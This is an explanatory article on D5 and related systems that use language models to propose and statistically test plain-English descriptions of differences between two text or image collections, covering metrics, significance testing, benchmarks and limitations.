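# D5: finding and describing differences between datasets with language models

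## The task of describing how two collections of text differ

D5 is a task in which a computer system compares two large collections of text and describes in plain English how they differ. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, defined the task and built a first system for it in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), which they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The name refers to the five D words in "goal driven discovery of differences between text distributions via language descriptions".

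Zhong and colleagues use a medical running example. Doctors want to compare the side effects of two drugs, and they have a large pile of reports that patients wrote after taking each one. A doctor reads some of the reports, gets the impression that patients on drug A mention paranoia more often, and then has to go back through both piles to check. This is slow, and the impression depends on which reports the doctor happened to read. Nobody checks a difference that nobody noticed. Zhong and colleagues expected people to struggle even when comparing five texts with five others, so when they built an interface for this, they picked out representative texts and highlighted the telling phrases.

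### Input and output

A D5 problem starts from two collections, Corpus A and Corpus B, and a goal, in which the user states what they want to learn. In the drug example, the goal is to compare the side effects of drug A and drug B. A full goal also includes where the texts came from, how they were divided into two corpora, and who is asking.

The output is a set of predicates, which are phrases that are true or false of a single text, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia". Each predicate is proposed to be true more often in one corpus than in the other. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, a follow-up from the same group, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat a predicate as a function that returns 1 or 0 for each text. Their example "discusses the U.S. Election" returns 1 for a question about whether Georgia is a swing state this year, although the question contains none of the predicate's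 words.

A predicate has to apply to a single text. "Includes slang" is therefore usable, but "is more likely to include slang" is not, because it describes a collection and can't be judged true or false of one message.

In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) give a good reason to compare two collections rather than describe one, though they apply the task to photographs of traffic instead of text. A description of one collection alone is either trivial ("there are cars") or an endless inventory. A second collection shows which properties are ordinary background. Comparison also turns a question into a way of sorting the data. To learn how cars differ between two countries, for example, a researcher can sort the pictures by country.

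### Validity

Zhong and colleagues judge a predicate by two standards, validity and relevance. Validity measures how much more often the predicate is true in one corpus than in the other. Write $h$ for the predicate, $x$ for a text, and $T(h,x)$ for how certain people are that $h$ is true of $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)],$$

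which is the average certainty over Corpus A minus the average certainty over Corpus B.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each corpus holds 1,000 patient reports, and people are certain whether each one "mentions feelings of paranoia." If the predicate is true of 300 reports in Corpus A and 220 in Corpus B, the averages are 0.30 and 0.22, so $V = 0.08$. The value of $V$ ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when a predicate is equally common in both corpora.

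Real readers are less certain, so $T$ averages the answers of three crowdworkers for each text. "Certainly yes" counts as 1, "likely yes" as 0.75, "neutral" as 0.5, "likely no" as 0.25 and "certainly no" as 0. A worker can also answer that the question is confusing, which counts as two scores of 0.5 and so moves the average closer to 0.5 than "neutral" does. If the three answers are "certainly yes", "likely yes" and "confusing", $T$ is about 0.69; with "neutral" in place of "confusing", it would be 0.75. The instructions also warn workers not to treat, for example, a reviewer's praise for the flight as praise for the breakfast.

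Paying people to read is expensive, so Zhong and colleagues estimate $V$ from a random sample of texts that the system has not seen. They then run a one-sided t-test of the null hypothesis that the true value is zero or less. With 100 reports a side, the invented percentages above would give a p-value of roughly 0.10, which is weak evidence, but with 1,000 a side it would be far below 0.001.

Validity is the difference between two shares, not their ratio. A symptom that appears in 2% of one corpus and 0.1% of the other is twenty times as common in the first, but its validity is only 0.019, well below that of the paranoia predicate. If the rare symptom is dangerous, a doctor might want the opposite ranking.

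This measure is still in use. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's internal activity to find candidate differences with less computation. A model then judges whether each candidate applies to each text, and the candidate's frequency in one collection is subtracted from its frequency in the other. By this measure, the chatbot Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in users' questions 20 percentage points more often than other leading models.

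### Relevance

A predicate can be perfectly valid but useless. Suppose Corpus A holds student essays with high scores, Corpus B holds essays with low scores, and the goal is to learn how the writing styles differ. "Achieves higher scores" is true of every essay in A and none in B, so it has the highest possible validity, but it only repeats the rule used to sort the essays. Every D5 problem has an answer like this, because some rule always determines which text goes in which corpus, and a search for the highest validity alone would tend to find that answer.

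The second standard is therefore relevance, a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for how well a hypothesis (a predicate the system has proposed but not yet tested) serves the user's goal. For the question about style, "write in first person" gets a 2. "Use the word 'I'" gets a 1 because it points towards a style without quite being one. "Argue for abortion" gets a 0, even if the better essays do so far more often.

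Raters score relevance separately from validity, assuming that the hypothesis is true. Relevance is subjective because it depends on what the user wants. Zhong and colleagues also tried two similar ratings, novelty and significance. Novelty is how hard the hypothesis would be to think of without seeing the texts. It would be novel to find that negative airline reviews mention a language barrier with the crew, but not that they use negative language. Significance is how useful the hypothesis is to know. For example, a retailer can do much more about a complaint that the wrench is missing than about a complaint that the product is bad.

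### The 2022 system

D5 grew out of an earlier system that did not take a goal as input. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 as the proposer, the model that reads samples and writes hypotheses. GPT-3 could take in only a short prompt, so each prompt contained five texts from each side and an unfinished sentence about how the second group compared with the first, which GPT-3 completed.

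GPT-3 had not learned to do this, and no training data existed, so the group made some. They drew up 302 hypotheses, had GPT-3 write texts to fit each one, and paid crowdworkers to remove the texts that did not fit. Then they fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) to state the hypothesis when given five texts that fit it and five that did not.

A hypothesis based on ten texts may not hold for thousands, so a second model, the verifier, tested each of 60 hypotheses on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each side. For each pair, it answered a question such as whether sentence A is more positive than sentence B, then answered it again with the sentences swapped so that any bias toward answering yes would cancel out. A hypothesis scored one point for each pair it sorted correctly and half a point for each tie. The system kept the five hypotheses with the highest average scores.

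The researchers tested the system on 54 classification tasks, each with two classes of text and a human description of one class ("is about sports", "is against feminism"). For each task, they compared the system's five descriptions with the human one, without knowing which version of the system had written them. The table shows the number of tasks on which the best of the five matched the human description in meaning or came close.

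| Proposer | Fine-tuned | Re-ranked by verifier | Same meaning | Close | Share of 54 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | no | no | 4 | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | no | yes | 11 | 6 | 31% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | yes | yes | 22 | 11 | 61% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | yes | yes | 31 | 10 | 76% |

Checking alone raised the small model's score from 4 tasks to 17, with no change to the model that wrote the hypotheses. Fine-tuning roughly doubled that score. A version that could only repeat the 302 training hypotheses succeeded on 10 tasks, so repetition does not explain the fine-tuned model's score. Allowing five guesses makes the results look better than they would with one. When only its first-ranked description counted, the largest model succeeded on 59% of tasks.

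In another respect, the scoring was too harsh because it treated the human descriptions as correct. One well-known dataset is meant to separate subjective from objective sentences. The system described the two classes as film reviews and plot summaries, and the raters marked both answers as unrelated to the human labels. But the dataset's creators had built it from review snippets and plot summaries, so the system described the data better than the labels did. These two tasks account for two of the largest model's six outright failures.

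The system also exposed a flaw in a collection of spam messages by reporting that the spam contained more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues then gave a spam filter trained on that collection ten of their own research messages, all containing links. The filter marked all ten as spam, but none once the links were removed. The researchers hoped that such descriptions would eventually help people oversee complicated machine learning systems.

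### What D5 changed

D5 keeps the division between a model that proposes differences and a model that checks them. Its main addition is the user's goal, which it takes as input. The 2022 system could not take into account that a doctor, for example, cares about side effects and not spelling, so it could only look for whatever best separated the two collections.

D5 also prompts its proposer with written instructions instead of fine-tuning it. Zhong and colleagues considered training a smaller model on hypotheses written by people, but dropped the idea after a small trial on clusters of Wikipedia text. In that trial, they wrote two to four valid hypotheses per comparison themselves, while GPT-3 produced four to six.

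The last change is that D5's validator, the successor to the verifier, judges texts one at a time instead of in pairs. For a yes-or-no predicate, this changes less than it seems to. If a predicate is true of a share $p$ of one corpus and $q$ of the other, an error-free verifier that awards half a point for ties gives it a score of $(1 + p - q)/2$. This equals $(1+V)/2$, so validity $V$ carries the same information and is easier to read. The paranoia example would score 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. However, D5 can no longer use comparative predicates such as "is longer in sentence length", which have no truth value for a single text.

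### Word counts and Naive Bayes

People compared corpora by computer long before language models could write hypotheses, mostly by counting words. Counting takes little computation and anyone can repeat it, but it goes wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, tried several versions on speeches about abortion in the United States Senate. Raw counts made "the", "of", "and", "is", "to" and "a" Republican words, because they favour whichever side talks more. Dividing by each party's total helped, and brought out the Republican emphasis on babies and the Democratic emphasis on women. But common words still crowded the lists, because their frequencies vary most from sample to sample. Deleting such words in advance doesn't solve this either, because it removes "her", which surely matters in a debate about abortion, and leaves in "Senate".

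Naive Bayes is a simple classifier, but it is more sophisticated than counting words. It learns how strongly each word indicates one corpus or the other, treating the words as independent, and an analyst can read off the words with the greatest weight. Zhong and colleagues compared its top five words with D5's descriptions on some of their artificial test problems. Naive Bayes did well when single words were enough to identify the genre, such as "yo" for rap lyrics, but badly on biblical scripture, which is recognizable mainly by its sentence structure.

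Naive Bayes failed worst when the goal was to find how an English corpus and a German corpus differed in topic. It returned words like "the" and "die", the German article. In the Senate speeches, common words were noise, which better statistics can reduce, as Monroe and colleagues later showed. Here, "the" and "die" are the best evidence of which corpus a text belongs to, and if they were deleted, the next words on the list would also be English and German. Better counting doesn't help because the method has no representation of the question. D5 takes the goal as input, so it can ignore the difference in language and report the difference in topic.

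The comparison with Naive Bayes relied on examples and had no score, and plain Naive Bayes is not the strongest word-based method available. Zhong and colleagues recommend D5 as a complement to the older tools. Anyone can recount a word and get the same number, but deciding whether a patient's report "mentions feelings of paranoia" takes judgement, and in D5 a language model makes most of those judgements.

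## How the system proposes and tests descriptions

Zhong and colleagues divide each corpus in half before running D5. The proposer and validator use only one half, the exploration split. The researchers reserve the other half, the validation split, so that people can check the system's discoveries (the hypotheses that pass its own test) on texts it has never processed.

### Choosing the texts

The average corpus in OpenD5, the paper's collection of 675 real problems, has about 17,000 texts, but a prompt has room for a few dozen at most. A handful picked at random may show no difference between the corpora, since most patient reports about two drugs, for example, look alike. So the system first fine-tunes RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict which corpus each text came from. It then ranks the texts by the classifier's confidence and draws 25 at random from the top 5% of Corpus A and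 Corpus B.

The classifier does not take the goal as input, so it ranks highest the texts with the strongest signs of their origin, even if those signs are irrelevant to the goal. If the reports on drug A came from a forum where everyone signs off with a username, the top 5% might be the reports with the most usernames. The proposer can only describe side effects that appear in the texts it gets. Later prompts partly make up for this weakness because they draw on the top 20% and then on the whole exploration split.

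As the system adds texts to a prompt, it also keeps any single word from appearing much more often on one side than on the other. The limit is a quarter of the number of samples, or about six extra appearances for 25 texts. Without this rule, the proposer could propose hypotheses such as 'uses the word "hey" more often', which a simple word count would find. The system also cuts each text to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the whole prompt to 3,200, so only about a dozen texts fit if they are long.

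### Writing the hypotheses

The prompt contains the chosen texts, the goal and an instruction to list hypotheses. The proposer is either GPT-4 or text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The system prompts the proposer with new sets of texts until it has 60 hypotheses, which takes about ten prompts.

On OpenD5, the prompts also contained a few example hypotheses, which GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected as meaningful. The proposer therefore had more human guidance than the goal alone. Zhong and colleagues made sure the discoveries they reported were clearly different from the examples, and they left the examples out when measuring how well the proposer used the goal.

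Many hypotheses are comparisons between the corpora instead of usable predicates. The system uses a standard part-of-speech tagger to find comparative adjectives and adverbs, and has GPT-3 rewrite any hypothesis that contains one. For example, GPT-3 changes "is more likely to include slang or colloquial terms" to "includes slang or colloquial terms".

Sometimes the rewriting changes the claim. "Sounds happier than those from Group B" becomes "sounds happy", but a gloomy corpus can sound happier than a very gloomy one without containing any happy texts. The tagger also misses comparisons that have no comparative word. When the system compared reviews of American Airlines and Delta, the proposer produced "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Read literally, this is true only of reviews of American Airlines, so it would separate the corpora even if both airlines'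 staff were equally rude.

### The validator

The validator is Flan-T5, an open model from Google with 11 billion parameters. For each text $x$ and predicate $h$, it produces a score $T'(h,x)$ between 0 and 1 for whether the predicate is true of the text. The estimated validity is then

$$V'(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T'(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T'(h,x)],$$

with both averages taken over the exploration split. This is the formula for validity $V$ with the model's judgement in place of people's.

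To bring the two closer together, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5 on 3,138 pairs of a hypothesis and a text, each with crowdworkers' ratings. They chose the pairs using three language models, giving equal weight to pairs that each model had judged true and pairs it had judged false. They also trained three versions of the validator, each on two thirds of the problems, and tested each problem with the version that had not trained on it, because the others might have memorized the crowdworkers' ratings.

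Zhong, Zhang and colleagues report on their code page a rank correlation of 0.765 between the validator's scores and human ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Without the fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.664. They also trained versions with 3 billion and 700 million parameters to imitate the large one, and these reached 0.750 and 0.746.

Those small versions matter because validation takes a lot of computing. The validator runs once for each pair of a hypothesis and a text, so testing 60 hypotheses on two exploration splits of average size would take about a million runs. The published code can also test on a subsample or stop testing hypotheses early if they look unpromising. In practice, the validator ran for two hours per problem on one A100, a high-end graphics processor. The proposer cost about $2.40 per problem in OpenAI fees at May 2023 prices, or $0.80 with gpt-3.5-turbo.

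### The significance test

A positive $V'$ may be due to chance, because two samples from the same set of reports will almost never contain exactly the same share of reports involving paranoia. The system therefore runs a t-test for each hypothesis to calculate a p-value, $p'$. This is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the predicate were no more common in Corpus A than in Corpus B. The system drops every hypothesis with $p'$ above 0.001.

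Take the invented drug example again, and suppose the validator answers yes for 30% of the reports on drug A and 22% of those on drug B. Then $V' = 0.08$. With $n$ reports on each side, the standard error, which measures how much this difference typically varies from sample to sample, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{n} + \frac{0.22 \times 0.78}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 reports a side, the standard error is about 0.02. The test statistic $t$ is the difference divided by the standard error, here about 4.1. Chance alone would produce a value that high about once in 50,000 tries, so the hypothesis passes. With the same percentages but only 200 reports a side, the standard error is 0.044 and $t$ is about 1.8. Chance alone would produce a value that high about once in 30 tries, so the system drops the hypothesis. A hypothesis needs a $t$ of roughly 3.1 to pass, which in this example takes about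 570 reports a side.

The cut-off is 0.001, much stricter than the usual 0.05, because the system runs so many tests. Sixty worthless hypotheses would produce three false discoveries on average at 0.05, but only 0.06 at 0.001. The system then swaps the corpora and repeats the process to find what is more common in Corpus B, which doubles the number of tests. If every hypothesis on all 675 problems were worthless, about 80 should pass by chance, far fewer than the 3,296 discoveries the system reported.

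This estimate is somewhat too favourable, because the system tests its hypotheses on the same half of the data it used to propose them. The proposer writes a hypothesis to fit the texts in the prompt, and the test then counts those texts as evidence for it. Ten prompts of 25 texts are a small part of an average exploration split, so the effect is probably minor there, but it could be serious in a corpus of a few hundred texts.

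Later work often uses separate data to propose and test hypotheses. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, propose hypotheses from one set of model responses and test them on another. They keep all responses to the same prompt in one set so that near-copies don't appear in both. They also adjust the cut-off for accepting a hypothesis to the number of tests, so that on average no more than 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be false. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) also scores its hypotheses only on held-out responses.

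### What a small p-value leaves open

Even a small difference can produce a small $p'$ if the corpora are large, because the standard error shrinks as they grow. With enough texts, almost any difference passes. The table shows the smallest difference that would pass if a predicate were true of 22% of Corpus B.

| Texts per corpus | Smallest difference that passes |
|---|---|
| 200 | 14 percentage points |
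| 1,000 | 6 points |
| 8,500 (average exploration split) | 2 points |
| 100,000 | 0.6 points |

A user with a large dataset should therefore look at $V'$ first and treat $p'$ as a minimum requirement. Jiang and colleagues instead count a difference as valid if it exceeds one percentage point. But with 200 texts from each corpus, a predicate that is equally common in both corpora would clear that threshold by chance about 40% of the time, so it makes sense to use both the threshold and $p'$.

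The test also treats the validator's answers as correct. Suppose the validator answers yes for a share $s$ of the reports that mention paranoia and a share $f$ of those that don't. If these shares are the same for both drugs, the measured difference is $V' = (s - f)V$, where $V$ is the true difference, so the errors shrink the difference but cannot create one. With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a true difference of 0.08 becomes 0.064.

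Errors that affect one corpus more than the other are worse. For example, paranoia might be equally common with both drugs, at 22%, but the validator might mistake ordinary anxiety for paranoia. If reports of anxiety without paranoia make up 10% of Corpus A and 2% of Corpus B, the validator will label 32% of Corpus A and 24% of Corpus B as paranoia. With 1,000 reports in each corpus, this false difference easily passes the significance test, and more data would make it look more certain.

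When the system compared tweets from bots and from people, it found that the bots more often used keywords related to business, finance or trading. The validator estimated the difference at 0.35, with a $p'$ of about $10^{-95}$. Crowdworkers, who judged a much smaller sample from the validation split, put it at 0.08, with a p-value of 0.03. The difference is probably real, but the tiny $p'$ is not evidence that it is as large as the validator estimated.

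### Training the proposer on its own best guesses

Checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with one, so a model might improve by producing many hypotheses and learning from those that score best. Zhong and colleagues tried this in a small experiment. They could not fine-tune text-davinci-003, so they used Flan-T5 as both proposer and judge, and made the task much easier. Each problem had two groups of four texts, with each group drawn from a different cluster of similar texts. If one group were "dog, cat, pig, cow" and the other "phone, laptop, desk, cup", a good answer would be "mentions an animal".

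For each of 30,000 mini-problems, the model wrote eight hypotheses and scored them itself on the eight texts in the prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned it to produce the highest-scoring hypothesis. To see whether the training generalized, they tested the model on mini-problems from corpora they had left out of it.

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V'$, as judged by the model (1,500 mini-problems) | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
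| $V$, as judged by crowdworkers (200 mini-problems) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

People judged that the hypotheses had improved, and the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). But it was only a fifth as large as the model's own scores indicated.

Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring of eight hypotheses trains the model to produce more hypotheses that are true, but also more that the judge overrates. The problem is worse when the same model proposes and judges the hypotheses, because if it misinterprets a phrase when proposing, it will make the same mistake when judging.

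Most of the gap existed before training, when the model already scored its hypotheses about three times as high as people did. If that ratio had held, a gain of 0.15 in $V'$ would have meant a gain of nearly 0.05 in $V$, but the gain in human ratings was 0.03. With only 200 mini-problems and rounded figures, this shortfall at most suggests that training widened the ratio. It is clearer that once a model has trained against a judge, the judge's scores are no longer good evidence of how much the model has improved, so the improvement needs to be measured separately. Zhong and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as validators get better at predicting human judgement.

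### How later systems changed the parts

GoalEx, described in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023), applies the method to a single corpus. A model proposes 30 to 50 descriptions of possible clusters, and a second model decides which texts fit each one. A t-test doesn't apply because there is no second corpus to compare with, so an optimisation program picks a fixed number of descriptions so that, as nearly as possible, each text fits exactly one. The program minimises a total penalty, which includes 1 for every text that fits no description and a smaller amount, usually 0.5, for every extra description that a text fits.

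The goal makes a large difference here. On artificial texts that varied in topic, style and language, GoalEx sorted almost perfectly by language when given that goal. A leading method based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) received the same goal as an instruction but did no better than chance. On real corpora, however, a third of the texts fitted none of the descriptions GoalEx chose. Wang and colleagues argue that leaving a text out can be better than forcing it into a cluster that doesn't fit.

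*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces VisDiff, which compares sets of images. One model writes captions for 20 images from each set, and GPT-4 proposes differences from the captions. To test these proposals, VisDiff replaces yes-or-no questions with CLIP, a model that turns images and phrases into embeddings that can be compared directly. CLIP processes each image and each phrase only once, so testing 60 hypotheses on 17,000 images takes about 17,000 runs instead of a million. CLIP was also more accurate than the question-answering models the researchers tried, partly because its scores are continuous. On the hardest test problems, VisDiff's first answer was right 61% of the time.

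In D5, GoalEx and VisDiff, the proposer has to find a pattern in a few dozen samples. *Explaining Datasets in Words*, the 2024 follow-up to D5, uses statistics to find the pattern first. Zhong and colleagues build predicates into ordinary statistical models. Each predicate gets a weight $w$, and the probability of a text is proportional to $e^{w}$ if the predicate is true of it. If several predicates are true of a text, their weights add up. For example, if "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" a weight of 3, the model gives the highest probability to sports texts in other languages. The same method works for clusters, classes and trends, where the weights change gradually over time.

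The method starts with a direction in the space of embeddings because, unlike a phrase, a direction can be adjusted in small steps until it fits the data. It then sorts texts along that direction, prompts a language model to describe what the texts towards one end have in common, and uses the description as the predicate. It then repeatedly replaces whichever predicate contributes least. On five collections with known topics, the resulting clusters had an average F1 score of 0.64 (1 would be a perfect match), against 0.62 for GoalEx and 0.27 for prompting a language model for predicates alone. The method is still slow because a language model has to check every candidate predicate against every text.

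Statistical methods can also find misleading patterns. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) cites an analysis of political speech in which talk of national parks predicted a speaker's party. The parks are not a partisan issue, but public land is unevenly spread across the states. The paper's method lets researchers name such background factors, then looks for differences within each subgroup. In a test on summaries of congressional bills, where the topics of interest were rare in one corpus, it scored an F1 of 0.53. The same method without subgroups scored 0.23, and prompting a language model directly scored below 0.1.

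Current models can read far more at once than GPT-3 could, so a separate checking step may no longer be needed. Truetsch and colleagues tested this on traffic images, cropped so that each shows one car, pedestrian or other object. Their two-stage system proposes differences from 20 images from each set and ranks them using all the images, much as VisDiff does. The single-stage alternative gives one model 100 images from each set and has it do both steps at once.

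On images from the web, the two-stage system's first answer scored 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the single-stage system. The scores were 0.64 and 0.49 on driving images that CLIP had sorted, but close, at 0.56 and 0.53, on cleanly labelled driving images. The single-stage system also got worse much faster when the researchers mixed in unrelated images. Neither system could reliably find very rare differences, which limits their use on driving data, where one large dataset has 42 ambulances among 784,444 labelled vehicles.

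In the most telling test, Truetsch and colleagues shuffled the two sets together until they were statistically identical, and the single-stage system still named the original difference in 35% of cases. It could distinguish the two kinds of image but did not detect that both sets now contained them equally. The difference cancels out in the ranker because it averages over each whole set.

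## How well the system works and what its tests leave out

D5 is hard to grade because its users don't know the right answer in advance. A doctor who already knew how two drugs' side effects differed would have no reason to run it. Zhong and colleagues therefore tested the system on two sets of problems. SynD5 has 300 artificial problems with known answers, so a computer can score the results. OpenD5 has 675 real problems, nearly all without known answers, so people have to judge what the system finds.

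### SynD5

Every SynD5 problem contains one difference that is relevant to the goal and another, the distractor, that isn't. GPT-4 and Claude wrote 54,000 texts for these problems, each with a specified topic, genre and language, such as a French rap about a sports team recruiting athletes. If the goal concerns topic and the distractor is language, Corpus A might be entirely in English and Corpus B entirely in French, while 60%, 80% or 100% of the texts in A are about sports and the same share of B is about art. The correct answer is "is sports-related". "Is in English" separates the corpora perfectly, but it counts as wrong because the user didn't ask about language.

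The system got one guess per problem. With the validator, it guessed the hypothesis with the highest estimated validity, $V'$, and without it, a random hypothesis from the proposer's list. In the runs without a goal, the prompt said only that the user wanted to know how the corpora differed. Claude-v1.3, an early model from Anthropic, judged whether each guess meant the same as the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of guesses judged correct.

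| Proposer | Goal and validator | Validator only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 27 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Flan-T5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The goal and the validator helped every model, but even the best systems missed the right answer almost three times out of four. When GPT-4 had the goal but no validator, about one hypothesis in twelve was right. The proposer writes dozens of hypotheses, so its list probably included the right answer much more often than the validator ranked that answer first.

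GPT-4's 15% without the goal is surprisingly high, because the distractor has the highest possible validity and the validator should rank it first. One reason may be that in about a third of the problems the difference in the target dimension is also complete, so the two tie. About two thirds of the problems also come with one or two example hypotheses of the right kind, which would hint at the goal if the researchers left them in the prompt.

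Strict marking explains some of the low scores. The topics are narrow, and the judge is told to treat "sports" and "sports team recruiting new members" as related but not equivalent, so a guess can fail by being too general. When Zhong and colleagues also accepted related answers, GPT-4 scored 53% with the goal and validator, and 43% with the validator alone. Without the validator it scored 24%, whether or not it had the goal. The goal mattered much less under this looser marking. It may mainly help GPT-4 find the exact answer, or the "related" category may be too broad.

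Scores were also higher on texts written by people. On similar problems made from New York Times articles that differed in topic and location, GPT-4 scored 55% and gpt-3.5-turbo 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the goal, they scored 28% and 24%. The topics are broad, such as politics and arts, which probably makes an exact match easier.

The choice of judge matters a little. GPT-4's result fell from 27% to 23% when text-davinci-003 replaced Claude as judge. Truetsch and colleagues, who use a language model to mark descriptions of images, compared its marks with more than 1,000 of their own. The model's marks (0, 0.5 or 1) matched theirs for 80.3% of the descriptions, and the average error was 0.104, so nearly all the disagreements were by half a mark. Errors of that size can't explain the difference between 5% and 27%, but they could easily produce a gap of a few points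 between two systems.

SynD5 also leaves much of what D5 was built to do untested. Each corpus has only ten texts, so everything fits in one prompt, and the system doesn't have to search thousands of texts for the ones that reveal a difference. The differences are also large. The correct answer is true of at least six of the ten texts in Corpus A, whereas the real discoveries described below differ between corpora by an average of 12 percentage points.

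All the models in these tests date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a run of SynD5 on newer ones. The scores show what the goal and the validator each contribute, but they don't indicate how well a current model would do. Later researchers have built their own tests, and the resulting scores aren't comparable with the 27%. Dunlap and colleagues made 187 pairs of image sets with known differences, and Jiang and colleagues used film descriptions sorted by genre and chatbot answers written in different tones. For the follow-up to D5, Zhong and colleagues used five text collections, including news articles and congressional bills.

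### OpenD5

Two of the D5 authors looked for real problems in survey papers, courses on computational social science, ten years of language technology conference proceedings, and Kaggle, a site where people share datasets. Collecting and preparing them took nine months. Of the 675 problems, 278 are from the social sciences (for example, comparing reviews of female and male lecturers, or lies and honest messages in the board game Diplomacy), 169 from the humanities, 131 from machine learning and 87 from business. Only ten are about health, although the paper's running example is medical. A few are riddles, such as comparing words that contain the letter T with words that don't. Zhong and colleagues have since released 37 more problems.

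OpenD5's problems are not fully independent, because their corpora share texts. At 17,000 texts each, 1,350 corpora would contain about 23 million texts, but OpenD5 has only 4.4 million distinct ones, so the average text appears in about five corpora. Some of the labels are also approximate. For example, the researchers used software to guess lecturers' genders from their first names, then removed reviews whose pronouns contradicted the guess.

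The authors also guessed what experts in each field would want to know. Apart from machine learning, they had no research expertise in most of these fields.

### Relevance ratings

Zhong and colleagues tested whether giving the model the goal helps on real problems by having text-davinci-003 write hypotheses for 100 problems with different goals, both with and without the goal. Three of the researchers then rated the relevance of 400 hypotheses from 0 to 2, without knowing which had been written with the goal. With the goal, 79% of the hypotheses scored 2, 9% scored 1 and 12% scored 0. Without it, the figures were 52%, 16% and 32%. The hypotheses had not yet gone through the validator, so these ratings are not evidence that they were true.

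The paper's introduction puts the benefit of the goal at 12% on SynD5 and 31% on OpenD5, but the two figures are calculated differently. The 12% is the difference in percentage points between 15% and 27%, which is a relative gain of 80%. On OpenD5, the published table shows the share of hypotheses rated above 0 rising from 68% to 88%, which is 20 points, or about 29% in relative terms. The 31% can therefore only be a relative increase, and it is slightly higher than the table supports.

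Other raters also preferred the hypotheses written with the goal, but by a smaller margin. The last column shows how closely each group's ratings followed the authors' ratings; a value of 1 would mean an identical ranking.

| Rater | With goal | Without goal | Gap | Correlation with authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 1.68 | 1.20 | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
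| Crowdworkers | 1.56 | 1.44 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Giving the system the goal raised crowdworkers' relevance ratings by only a quarter as much as it raised those of Zhong and colleagues. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.10, so they hardly agreed on which hypotheses were relevant. Zhong and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may be noisy and untrustworthy, which would explain both results. But they rely on crowdworkers to measure validity, although that is a more objective question and those workers first had to pass an eight-question test with at most one mistake. Still, the only people who found a large effect on relevance were the ones who wrote the goals and built the system. All five kinds of rater found the hypotheses more relevant when the system had the goal, so the goal very likely helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

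The authors also rated the hypotheses for novelty and significance. When the system was given the research goal, the average scores rose from 0.97 to 1.24 for novelty and from 1.05 to 1.56 for significance, though the three raters agreed less on these scores than on relevance.

### The discoveries

On OpenD5 the system produced 3,296 discoveries, about five per problem. Roughly 4% of its hypotheses passed the test. The researchers could not afford to have people check every discovery, so they picked 21 by hand that were fully relevant, represented likely uses, needed no expert knowledge to judge, and seemed likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 texts. Checking these 21 cost about $1,500, and at that rate the full set would have cost more than $230,000.

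Thirteen of the 21 passed. The table shows six of them, with validity as judged by crowdworkers ($V$) and by the validator ($V'$).

| Corpus where the predicate is more common | Compared with | Discovery | $V$ | $V'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's speeches on immigrants | Trump's | "argues for a path forward to promote the fair and just treatment of immigrants" | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary | Reviews of Air Canada | "mentions lack of legroom" | 0.16 | 0.38 |
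| News headlines from 2020 | Headlines from 2019 | "discusses coronavirus-related topics" | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Happy moments described by women | Those described by men | "mentions children or family" | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| One cluster of poems | Other poems | "uses vivid imagery and metaphors to convey a feeling" | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| News headlines from 2010 | Headlines from 2014 | "mention disasters and crimes" | 0.03 | 0.09 |

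The coronavirus result is obvious, but it is a useful check that the system can find a difference that certainly exists. The legroom result is closer to the kind of finding an airline might pay for.

The validator's estimate ($V'$) was higher than the crowdworkers' ($V$) for all 13 discoveries, with averages of 0.29 and 0.12. Errors by the validator may not explain the whole gap. Crowdworkers who answer carelessly or choose middling answers make $V$ smaller. And if researchers choose discoveries partly because $V'$ is high, they will tend to choose ones where it happens to be too high.

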